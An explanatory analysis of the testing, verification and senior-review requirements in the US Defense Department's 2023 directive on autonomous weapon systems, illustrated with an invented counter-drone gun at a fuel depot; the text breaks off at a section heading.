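# Verification, validation and testing requirements in the 2023 US directive on autonomy in weapon systems (DoD Directive 3000.09)

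## What the directive covers and what its terms mean

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without a person directing each attack. It also covers weapons that automate only part of that work. The department, also called the Pentagon and, since 2025, the Department of War, issued the first version in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires the military to check and test the hardware and software of all these weapons. Some autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review, in which three high-ranking officials approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, meaning its operational use rather than its use in tests, exercises or experiments. As far as the public record shows, the 2023 text is still in force. President Donald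 Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released one by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

The directive is an order from the department's leadership to the department, not a law enacted by Congress. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved it. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the text, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a later administration can revise or replace it. The directive binds the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and every other part of the department. It does not list manufacturers, so its requirements reach them only through the part of the department that buys from them.

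A directive has more authority inside the department than a statement of principles. The defence researcher Lauren Kahn stresses in *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* that a directive sets policy, delegates authority and assigns responsibilities. The difference showed in October 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, published a survey of ten Pentagon AI projects. Four of the ten officials who answered said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets came in a memo, which is "not a department instruction," although the department had signalled that its staff should put them into practice.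 The department's 2020 AI ethical principles also began as a memorandum, but the 2023 directive requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with them.

The directive applies from design through purchase and testing to use in combat, and it covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes software that helps staff choose targets, unless the software is part of a weapon system.

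### Why the Pentagon wrote it twice

Horowitz calls the 2012 text the world's first policy on autonomous weapon systems. According to Kahn, its aim was to make accidents less likely, including those that could start or escalate an unwanted conflict. The Navy had relied on an automatic weapon since 1980, but the technology now central to the subject barely existed in 2012. Kahn notes that researchers at Stanford and Google were only just getting an algorithm to recognise cats in unlabelled pictures.

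The Pentagon must update, renew or cancel each directive every ten years, and this one was due at the end of 2022. By then some of its details were out of date. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted in 2022 that one of the three posts whose approval the directive required, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, no longer existed because the department had split it in two. Horowitz counts the ten-year rule among the reasons for the 2023 rewrite, along with the department's adoption of AI principles, its creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the war in Ukraine, and widespread misunderstanding of the 2012 text. The war had shown how easily jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which is a strong reason to want weapons that can operate without that link.

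In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) judges that the update clarified the policy more than it changed it. The update distinguished AI from autonomy, which people had often conflated, and added a working group to help officials with the reviews. It also made explicit that an older weapon needs review if a modification gives it autonomous functions that the policy covers.

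### Autonomous, semi-autonomous, operator-supervised

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ..." "Engage" here means attack. The Israeli Harpy drone fits this definition. According to CSIS, in its autonomous mode it circles over an area for up to nine hours, searches for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on the source. The person who launches it chooses the area and the kind of target but not the particular radar.

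A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find and track potential targets, rank selected ones, time the shot or guide itself to the target. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that explodes on impact, could keep chasing a target after losing contact with the operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), but a person had picked that target and flown the drone most of the way.

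An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The usual example is the Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects a ship from missiles and aircraft. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can follow, Horowitz explains, the sailor switches it to an automatic mode that fires faster than any human could. Phalanx does not need the senior review because it is operator-supervised and defensive.

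The words "intended" and "specific" can make these definitions hard to apply. A semi-autonomous weapon may be capable of choosing its own targets, as long as it is not intended to. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which by some measures could carry out a whole mission alone, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same aircraft could fall into either category, depending on the rules for its use. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group," but a particular model of tank does not. A harder case arises if a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have since scattered. According to Just Security, the definitions leave open whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, as members of a group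 that no longer exists.

Such questions matter a great deal for the senior review but less for testing, because the directive's testing requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. That is easy to miss. Kahn, in her article on the coming update, wrote that the directive did not apply to "fire-and-forget" smart bombs, but the 2012 definitions that CSIS quotes expressly list fire-and-forget homing munitions as semi-autonomous weapons, as does the 2023 glossary.

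### Human judgment and the missing "loop"

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a "human in the loop," which usually means a person who must approve each attack. A human "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can step in.

Both campaigners and Pentagon officials have misread the directive. Human Rights Watch described the 2012 text as the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Kahn traces that reading partly to the text's ten-year limit, which is an ordinary feature of Pentagon directives. Many Pentagon officials also thought the directive banned such weapons, and saw the ban as an obstacle. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements at the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that existing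 policy required a human in the decision cycle. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same two months later. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis, replied that no Pentagon policy contained such a rule, and added that the directive exempted Pelini's own field from senior review.

A Pentagon official was still using the phrase in June 2026, telling Bloomberg that the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." NDTV carried the story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official's statement may be a fair account of current practice, but the 2023 text does not require that practice, which could change without a revision to the directive. The same story reported on a new targeting doctrine that describes a future in which AI systems initiate actions while humans monitor them.

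Horowitz says the omission was deliberate. He thinks talk of a loop suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. He imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where jamming has cut all communications. After launch, the missile searches for a target by itself and nobody can call it back. Horowitz still counts the commander's decision to authorise force and the operator's decision to launch as human judgment.

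Critics can fairly object that "appropriate" has no formal definition, so nobody can tell from the standard alone whether a given weapon meets it. The US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the setting. That argument has some merit, since a gun defending a ship at sea and a robot tank in a town pose different problems.

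The missile case shows why testing matters so much, and why it matters more the less a person supervises the weapon in flight. All the human judgment happens before launch, and the operator can judge well only by knowing how the seeker will respond to whatever it meets. That knowledge has to come from tests and from training that draws on them. Likewise, under the 2023 text, verification, validation and testing, along with training and doctrine, are to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and will keep to the time and area its commander intended.

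### Checking and testing, with an invented example

The directive's glossary does not define verification, validation or the two kinds of testing. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks that a system matches its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need where they will use it.

Suppose the Army orders a trailer-mounted gun to protect a fuel depot from small attack drones. Once a soldier switches it on, it fires by itself. The specification requires it to detect any flying object between 20 centimetres and two metres across within a kilometre, fire within two seconds, and hit nine times out of ten. Engineers find that the gun meets every requirement, so it passes verification. At the depot, the guards use their own small quadcopter to inspect the fence, and on the first morning the gun shoots it down. The quadcopter fit the specified size and range,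 so the gun worked as designed. It fails validation because whoever wrote the specification forgot to account for friendly drones.

Developmental testing takes place during design and engineering, to find faults and check requirements. Here the engineers would fly target drones over a range. They might find that heavy rain causes radar errors, and fix the problem. Operational testing comes later, before full fielding, and has real users operate a production-like gun under realistic conditions. Ordinary soldiers would run it at night and in bad weather while an opposing team sent in decoys and tried to jam it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test director) oversees this work independently of the programmes that build the weapons. Either kind of test can supply evidence for verification or validation. The quadcopter problem might have been found on the range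 if someone had thought to test for it, but it is much more likely to appear when real guards follow their normal routine.

If the gun also has a camera, software might decide from the picture whether an object is a drone or a bird. Programmers can't write rules for that with much success, so developers instead collect many labelled pictures and run a learning algorithm over them. This produces a model that sorts new pictures. Such a model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules somebody wrote. If all the pictures date from summer and the depot is under snow, the model may do worse. Engineers call such a gap between the conditions of training or testing and those of use a distribution shift. The usual remedy is to retrain on new data, which produces a changed model. A weapon can be autonomous without a learned component, as the Harpy's stored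 library of radars shows, and the directive's definitions of autonomy don't mention machine learning. In the CSIS analysis, Allen asked in 2022 for a formal definition of "AI-enabled." The 2023 glossary does not contain one, although the directive's text sets extra tests for systems "incorporating AI capabilities."

### Failure and unintended engagement

The Department of Defense defines failure as more than a breakdown. The term covers any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or any inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed." The listed causes include coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so a weapon that an enemy has fooled has failed even if every part of it worked. Because the definition says "intended or designed," a programme cannot rule out a failure just by showing that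 the weapon met its specification. The depot gun performed as designed when it shot down the guards' quadcopter, but hardly as anybody intended, so on a plain reading the incident counts as a failure.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, but not harm to bystanders within those limits. If a commander sends a weapon against a warehouse that he believes holds ammunition but that actually holds grain, the error seems to fall outside the definition, because the weapon struck the object he chose.

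The policy is to minimise failures, which the glossary defines as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." It does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." This qualification is reasonable, since a gun that never fired would avoid hitting the wrong target but fail to protect the depot. But the directive sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable." If tests showed that one in two hundred of the depot gun's shots hit the wrong target, somebody in the Pentagon would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

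## What the 2023 text requires of testing

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive sets out its testing requirements in two places. Paragraph 1.2.a lists the results that testing, along with training and doctrine, must support, and the one-page Section 3 lists the checks. The waiver for urgent military need can lift the senior review but not the requirements in Section 3. Neither passage names the documents that a test team must hand over, but most of them can be inferred from the wording, as the invented example of the gun at the fuel depot shows.

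### Adaptive enemies, limits and robustness

A weapon must "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. To test this, testers need a written prediction before the trial begins. For the depot gun, the prediction would describe how it will respond to one drone, ten drones, a flock of geese or a drone in fog. Testers then need records of what the gun did and an explanation for every mismatch. A gun can function as anticipated without working well. If it reliably misses half its targets in fog, as predicted, its crew can plan around the fog. A gun that hits more often on average but misses in no discernible pattern may serve the crew worse.

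Because the adversary is "adaptive," one scripted attack is not enough. The opposing team has to attack, study how the gun responded, and then attack differently, perhaps with drones that fly like gulls or approach from behind the fuel tanks. The testers would produce a list of countermeasures, with reasons for including or omitting each, and results from several rounds. The 2023 text refers to adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures," a phrase absent from the 2012 text. Testers must therefore consider what an enemy could really do, but a programme can also leave out any countermeasure it considers impracticable.

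The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The 2012 text had only the time limit. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, concludes in *NOTEWORTHY*, a clause-by-clause commentary, that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography." However, the directive sets no maximum, so a weapon that operated for nine hours over a whole district could comply if the commander intended it.

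Logs of time and position for every engagement would show whether the weapon kept to its limits. The fallback is harder to test, because testers have to create conditions in which the weapon cannot keep to them, for instance by jamming its satellite navigation, and then show that it detects the problem and stops. A weapon that has lost contact with its operator cannot get further input, so the jammed air-to-air missile that Horowitz imagines could only break off the engagement.

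Finally, weapons must be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures." The directive defines failure broadly, so robustness covers much more than broken parts. Testers need to estimate how often the gun attacks the wrong thing and how much harm results. The harm depends heavily on the surroundings, since a stray round does less damage over an empty field than over a village. To get these estimates, engineers would cause faults on purpose. They might block part of the radar, feed the camera a frozen image or have a tired soldier enter the wrong setting, and record whether the gun fails safely.

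### Emergent behaviour, cyber-attack and AI

Section 3 requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior." Neither version of the directive defines "emergent behavior," but engineers generally use the term for something a whole system does that nobody built into any of its parts. Suppose the Army puts two depot guns side by side. The first gun hits a drone, and a 30-centimetre piece of wreckage falls through the air. The second gun fires at the wreckage because it is a flying object of the specified size, and this makes more fragments. Soon both guns are firing all their ammunition at debris, although each has met its specification.

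Testers cannot script a test for behaviour they do not foresee, but they can search for it. They can run thousands of simulated engagements, varying the number of drones and guns and the weather, then pick out the strange results and reproduce the worst ones on a range. They would then list each behaviour they found, its cause and what the programme did about it. A short list might mean that the weapon has few unexpected behaviours or that the search was not thorough, so officials would also need to know how widely the team looked. Because the directive requires only "analysis," a desk study with no live trial might satisfy it.

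The cyber clause is more specific. It requires repeated cyber testing under the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.89, *Test and Evaluation* (2020), to verify that the weapon can survive "in contested cyberspace." Under Department of War guidance, programmes should start early and repeat the cycle of planning, testing and reporting. Preparation includes studying current threats and mapping the "attack surface," the points where an intruder could get in. Programmes can assess the risks through a tabletop exercise, a discussion resembling a wargame. According to the Department of Defense's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* (2021), the exercise should identify a system's potential vulnerabilities, how an attacker could exploit them, and the effect on the mission.

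A course outline from CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, lists three forms of testing proper: security verification, cooperative testing and adversarial testing. A memo from DOT&E (2014), the operational test director's office, described an adversarial assessment as a check on whether a unit equipped with the system can support its missions while withstanding representative cyber threats. The department has since replaced that memo. In such an assessment at the depot, testers would try to break into the gun's software and see whether the guards could still protect the fuel during the attack. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) now prescribes procedures for the developmental part of this work.

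For AI, testing must "verify and validate that the AI is robust according to design requirements." The glossary's definition of "robust AI" comes from the department's 2022 responsible AI strategy. Elsewhere, the directive says the system should be resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing (deception with false signals). A test team would therefore need written requirements for the model, results broken down by condition, and a record of attempts to fool it.

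The phrase "according to design requirements" is the weak point, because the programme building the weapon has a lot of influence over those requirements. Suppose the depot gun is required to tell drones from birds 95 times out of 100 in summer daylight. If it does, it is robust according to its design requirements even if it fails in snow. If the depot gets snow, the word "validate" gives an official some grounds to object. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* recommends that the department adopt definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including one for robustness. That would make programmes easier to compare, though each could still choose its own test conditions. Even a broad set of conditions would cover only part of what a learned component may encounter.

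Section 3 also requires tests of whether AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data," and it requires further testing and monitoring after a weapon changes.

### What changed from 2012

The 2023 update changed the testing requirements more than it changed the senior review. Horowitz told reporters on the day of the release that the update was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). That is fair for the senior review, which Scharre also considers largely unchanged in essence. The table compares Section 3 with its predecessor, Enclosure 2 of the Department of Defense's 2012 text. Its last two rows come from the main policy paragraphs.

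| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | "Rigorous" verification and validation; "realistic" developmental and operational testing | Same | Kept |
| Emergent behaviour | Analysis of unanticipated behaviour resulting from complex operational environments | Analysis of unanticipated behaviour | Reference to its cause cut |
| Cyber testing | None in Enclosure 2 | Repeated testing under Instruction 5000.89 | Added |
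| AI | No mention | Tests of robustness and rapid reprogramming | Added |
| Acquisition pathway | No mention | Testing required whatever the pathway or level of central oversight | Added |
| Changes after initial operational testing | Regression tests, which look for new faults that a software change has caused | Best available methods, data collection, monitoring | Fixed method cut, monitoring added |
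| Strength of assurance | Measures "will ensure" the results | Measures "will provide sufficient confidence" | Softened |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Extended |

The 2023 clause on emergent behaviour is shorter than the 2012 one and probably broader. The 2012 wording covered unexpected behaviour produced by a complex environment. The 2023 wording also covers two guns that trigger each other to fire, or a learned component that behaves oddly in a simple setting, but it gives testers less guidance on where to look.

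Scharre rightly calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure." But no test programme can ensure how a weapon will behave against tactics an enemy hasn't yet devised. The new wording reflects that limit more accurately, and is also easier for a programme to satisfy.

The opening of Enclosure 2 in the 2012 directive listed "loss of control of the system" as an outcome to prevent. The 2023 text refers instead to interference by unauthorised parties, which, read literally, would not include a weapon that goes out of control without an intruder. The broad definition of failure should cover that case, so the change may have little practical effect.

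The 2023 text also drops the 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not start choosing its own targets when communications fail. Testers could get a yes-or-no answer on this rule by cutting the link and watching whether the weapon chose new targets. If a programme intends the weapon to pick targets once the link fails, the weapon now has an autonomous mode and may need senior review. If the weapon does so by accident, only the general language on failures applies.

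The addition on acquisition pathways, the sets of rules that purchases follow, may matter most in practice. DOT&E's *DoD 5000* lists six pathways, including urgent purchases, major programmes and software, and Instruction 5000.89 provides test procedures for all except the purchase of services. Central offices have far less say on some pathways than on others. Scharre explains that the new clause applies the testing requirements even where the Office of the Secretary of Defense would not normally be involved. A military service therefore can't skip testing because it bought a drone as an urgent purchase or a prototype.

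Independent scrutiny covers fewer weapons than the testing requirement does. The operational test director evaluates only weapons under that office's oversight, and approves test plans only for major programmes and others designated for oversight. A small attack drone outside that group still needs testing, but the service that wants the drone may evaluate the results itself. A newer instruction applies operational test policy to "non-standard acquisition systems" as well, and overrides conflicting parts of Instruction 5000.89. DAU's *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024), an event page, described the newer instruction as pending at the time.

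### Who owes what

The military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies design the weapons and carry out the verification, validation and testing. They must do so whether one service or several will use the weapon, and even if it has no formal survivability requirement. They also certify that operators have the necessary training. Most of the evidence therefore comes from organisations that want the weapon, and three central offices have duties meant to ensure that it is reliable.

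The under secretary for research and engineering oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing and evaluates that testing to assess the risk of failures. The under secretary also oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" and the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy." Scharre expects these thresholds to help determine how safe and reliable a weapon must be to be approved.

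The thresholds appear in a clause about research and development priorities, with no deadline, and neither Section 3 nor the criteria for senior review mention them. The under secretary could comply by publishing firm minimums next month or by treating them as a long research project. Under the 2012 text, the predecessor of the under secretary's post was also responsible for the "establishment and enforcement" of standards for testing, safety and reliability. The 2023 text keeps the establishment of standards but drops the word "enforcement."

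The operational test director oversees standards for realistic operational testing, including what data to collect, and evaluates whether weapons under the director's oversight have met those standards. The director's methods for AI and autonomy came later, in the Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which cites the directive as part of its authority.

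The Chief Digital and AI Officer issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, monitors and evaluates that AI, and works with the other two offices on common test tools. The research and engineering office has an express duty to ensure that the non-AI parts get concrete, testable requirements, but the matching duty for the AI parts, which it shares with the Chief Digital and AI Officer, concerns the department's ethical principles. Much of what the directive demands of a learned component therefore depends on how well those principles can be turned into tests.

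### The ethical principles as test requirements

The department has five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The 2023 text reprints all five and applies them from design to use. Scharre notes that before then it was unclear how the directive and the principles were related.

"Reliable" is the easiest principle to turn into a test. It requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses," and testing must cover safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout the AI's life. The depot gun's programme would therefore need a written statement of use before any testing, for example against small drones above a fenced depot in a temperate climate, by day and night. Test results would count only for that use, so if the Army moved the gun to an Arctic airfield, it would need a new statement and new tests.

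A programme could exploit this by defining the use so narrowly that the AI is sure to pass. The directive partly remedies this by requiring combatant commanders to use weapons "in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification" and training. A narrow definition would therefore leave the Army with a gun that it may use in fewer places.

"Governable" AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department must be able "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." A team could test this by trying to provoke such behaviour, for example by flying the guards' own quadcopter past the gun and timing how long the crew takes to notice and intervene. If the crew needs four seconds and the gun fires within two, as its specification requires, the crew can't prevent the first shot even though the off switch works.

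Nobody can switch off a missile that is out of contact. The governability principle does not specify whether a person or the machine must disengage it, so a programme could cite the missile's own logic for breaking off an attack as meeting the principle. Tests of that logic would then be almost the only evidence that the missile is governable.

The "traceable" requirement concerns documentation more than testing. Staff need enough records of data sources and design methods to understand and audit the AI. Paragraph 1.2.a similarly requires that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain a weapon's technologies and data sources. Scharre connects the paragraph's requirement with deep learning, the kind of AI that has spread since 2012 and whose workings are often hard to explain.

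CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the five principles "not quite sufficient" to guide work from development through to operations. The department seems to have recognised this, since the directive tasks the under secretary for research and engineering and the Chief Digital and AI Officer with writing testable requirements for the principles. This suggests that the department did not yet have a full set in January 2023.

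### Open terms and missing numbers

The glossary does not define "rigorous," "realistic" or "sufficient confidence." "Rigorous" adds the least, since any programme would call its own tests rigorous. The references to enemy countermeasures and the operational test director's standards give "realistic" some content, but test conditions always differ from those of war, and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

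Officials could define "sufficient confidence" exactly by specifying the failure rate that the tests have to rule out and how sure they want to be. Suppose the Army will accept the depot gun only if fewer than one shot in 200 hits the wrong target. If the true rate were exactly one in 200, the chance of firing *n* shots without a wrong hit would be 0.995 to the power *n*. For 80% confidence, that chance must fall below 20%, which takes 322 shots without a wrong hit. For 95% confidence, it must fall below 5%, which takes 598. A single wrong hit raises both totals. These totals also apply only if the shots are independent and conditions on the range match those at the depot.

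The directive does not set either number. The programme can put one in its design requirements. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses military requirements, including Key Performance Parameters, which are a system's most important performance measures. The under secretary for research and engineering can set the minimum thresholds. Military Standard 882E, which the directive applies to the design of these weapons, governs system safety. If none of these sources sets a figure, the officials who approve the weapon in effect decide the question when they approve it.

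A memo can also change how much test evidence is needed for approval. On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed a memo on counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvers will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. The memo covers much more than autonomous weapons, and ExecutiveGov's report doesn't suggest that it amends the directive, but it is relevant to the depot gun, which is a counter-drone system. Like "sufficient", "low or manageable" is not a numerical threshold.

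The Pentagon's summary of the directive overstates one of its testing requirements. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists a requirement that a weapon "has demonstrated appropriate performance" and reliability under realistic conditions. The corresponding clause in the directive, among the criteria for senior review before fielding, requires only that testing "assess" performance and reliability, so a test can meet that requirement even if the weapon performs poorly.

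There is a good case for leaving the standard open. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the risks depend heavily on context, and compared a submarine-hunting drone, a massive swarm and a robot dog with a gun. He was discussing the new working group, but the point also applies to thresholds. One wrong shot in 200 might be acceptable from a gun firing over empty sea but not from one in a town. A single figure strict enough for the town could keep a useful gun off ships, and might block a weapon that harms fewer bystanders than the one it would replace. The technology also changes quickly, which is why Scharre welcomes the new freedom over test methods.

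The directive doesn't define "sufficient" or "acceptable", so a weapon can hardly fail on its error rate. If the depot gun hit the wrong target once in every 50 shots, officials could call that acceptable given the mission, and nobody could prove from the directive that they were wrong. This criticism doesn't apply to the whole text, because a weapon can still fail on procedure and on some features of its design. A programme that skipped cyber testing or gave the crew no way to deactivate the gun would plainly breach the directive.

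Although different weapons need different limits, each programme could still set its own maximum rate of unintended engagements before testing began, and an office outside the programme could approve it. The 2023 text partly provides for this through its testable requirements for non-AI elements and its minimum thresholds. It does not require an AI's design requirements to include such a rate, or require anyone to fix the rate before the results are known.

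## How test evidence reaches the senior review

When an autonomous weapon needs the senior review, three officials must judge whether its risks are acceptable, once before formal development and again before fielding. Most of the test evidence does not exist at the first review but should exist by the second.

### The two approvals

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, whose office oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons, in the second. The directive has no procedure for breaking a deadlock, so one refusal is apparently enough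 to stop a weapon.

To start the review, the organisation that wants the weapon, usually a military service, sends a request to the under secretary for policy, marked for the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. It does this before any decision to enter formal development. For the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start detailed engineering. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review, once engineers have worked through the main technical risks. A service can therefore build and try out early prototypes without this approval.

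If the officials approve, the service develops and tests the weapon, then sends another request before fielding it. Any operational use of a prototype also requires this request, because it counts as "fielding."

The officials must verify seven things at each review. The two lists overlap only in part.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it in the planned use | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it, and allow lawful use |
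| Limits on an attack | The design keeps attacks within the intended time, area and other limits, or makes the weapon stop or get operator input | No separate check |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety, anti-tamper and cyber protections are in place, and so is a monitoring regime |
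| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability "to a sufficient standard" | Tests assess performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness and suitability, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
| Training and doctrine | No separate check | Both are adequate, and operators and commanders use them |
| Controls and displays | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand them and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
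| AI ethical principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Legal review | A preliminary review is complete | The review is complete |

Both testing checks depend on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders. The plans reviewed before development must aim to establish reliability "to a sufficient standard," but the tests reviewed before fielding need only "assess" it, with no standard mentioned. Nothing requires officials to compare the test results with the plan they approved, perhaps years earlier. A careful official would do so anyway and could refuse a weapon that fell short, because passing the seven checks does not guarantee approval.

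The gaps in the right-hand column are also odd. Officials check the limits on time and area, and the risks to bystanders, when they have little more than drawings and early software. They have no separate duty to check, after testing, that the weapon stayed within those limits. The directive's general policy still requires sufficient confidence about the limits, and any decent assessment of "performance" ought to cover both subjects. Even so, repeating the two checks before fielding would take little extra effort and would be much more informative.

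Scharre explains that under the 2012 text, a single under secretary took part in both reviews until the department split that post in 2018. The under secretary for research and engineering now evaluates developmental testing but votes only on the test plan. The under secretary responsible for acquisition votes in the later review, when the test results are available.

### The working group

The 2023 text created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the officials at both reviews. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the department's general counsel, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, the operational test director, and the planning, communications, force structure and legal staffs of the Joint Chiefs. All members must be government employees or serving military personnel. The services that build the weapons are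 not represented, but they can ask the group for advice.

Scharre points out that the group cannot make decisions. The operational test director and the Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose offices should know most about realistic trials and the testing of AI, can therefore comment on a weapon but not vote on it. If the test director's representative objects that a munition has never flown against decoys in snow, the three officials could send the service back for winter trials, or they could approve the munition anyway without answering in writing. Section 4, which governs the reviews, does not require them to obtain the test director's own evaluation of the weapon. It also does not list any documents that must accompany a request, so the evidence could arrive as a summary by the service that wants approval.

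There is a reasonable case for keeping testers out of the vote. They can estimate how often a weapon will hit the wrong thing, but others are better placed to judge whether the military need justifies that rate. If the directive had required the test director to give a written opinion and the three officials to answer it, the officials would still have made the decision, but a gap in the evidence would have been harder to overlook.

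Somebody must also decide whether a weapon needs the review. Scharre recalls that under the 2012 text it was not clear where a service should ask. The working group now gives this advice on request. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it was still unclear who makes the decision, and a Pentagon official would not tell civil society groups whether any weapon had gone through the 2012 process. The directive's wording implies that the services make the initial decision, since they must submit any weapon "for which approval is required."

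The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that the purchasing rules require someone to document each decision that a weapon is exempt. Scharre compares this to adding a box to tick, so that no programme can overlook the question. But the directive does not assign anyone outside the programme to check those decisions.

### The flowchart and the exemptions

A one-page flowchart reduces the decision to a few yes-or-no questions. A single yes sends the weapon down the ordinary route, under the usual acquisition rules. It goes to the three officials only if every answer is no. A weapon needs no new review if an earlier senior approval already covers it. Otherwise it escapes the review only by belonging to one of four classes:

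- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against time-critical attacks or attacks by overwhelming numbers, and that target only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again by attacking only materiel;
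- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would presumably include a jammer that disables drones.

The exemptions remove only the senior review, so a semi-autonomous missile still needs the testing in Section 3 and a legal review.

The directive does not apply to unarmed systems or to software that is not part of a weapon. A program that recognises rocket launchers in pictures needs testing under the directive if it is inside a munition, but not if it runs on an analyst's computer and suggests targets for somebody else to strike. In either case, mistaking a lorry for a launcher could lead to the lorry being destroyed. Just Security warns that this boundary could become harder to maintain as AI systems begin to plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and autonomy moves from the individual weapon into the network around it.

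The 2023 directive widened the defensive exemptions from senior review. Scharre notes that the 2012 text exempted a supervised weapon only if people were at the same location and could shut it down by hand. Now they can supervise it remotely over a network. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is new, and Scharre points out that it is not limited to time-critical or mass attacks. Both changes suit a military that is buying more uncrewed vessels. They also make supervision depend on a communications link that an enemy can jam, so tests of an exempt weapon should include cutting that link.

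An exemption also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. A commander who wants to use an exempt weapon in another way must get specific approval through the senior review.

### Three weapons on the flowchart

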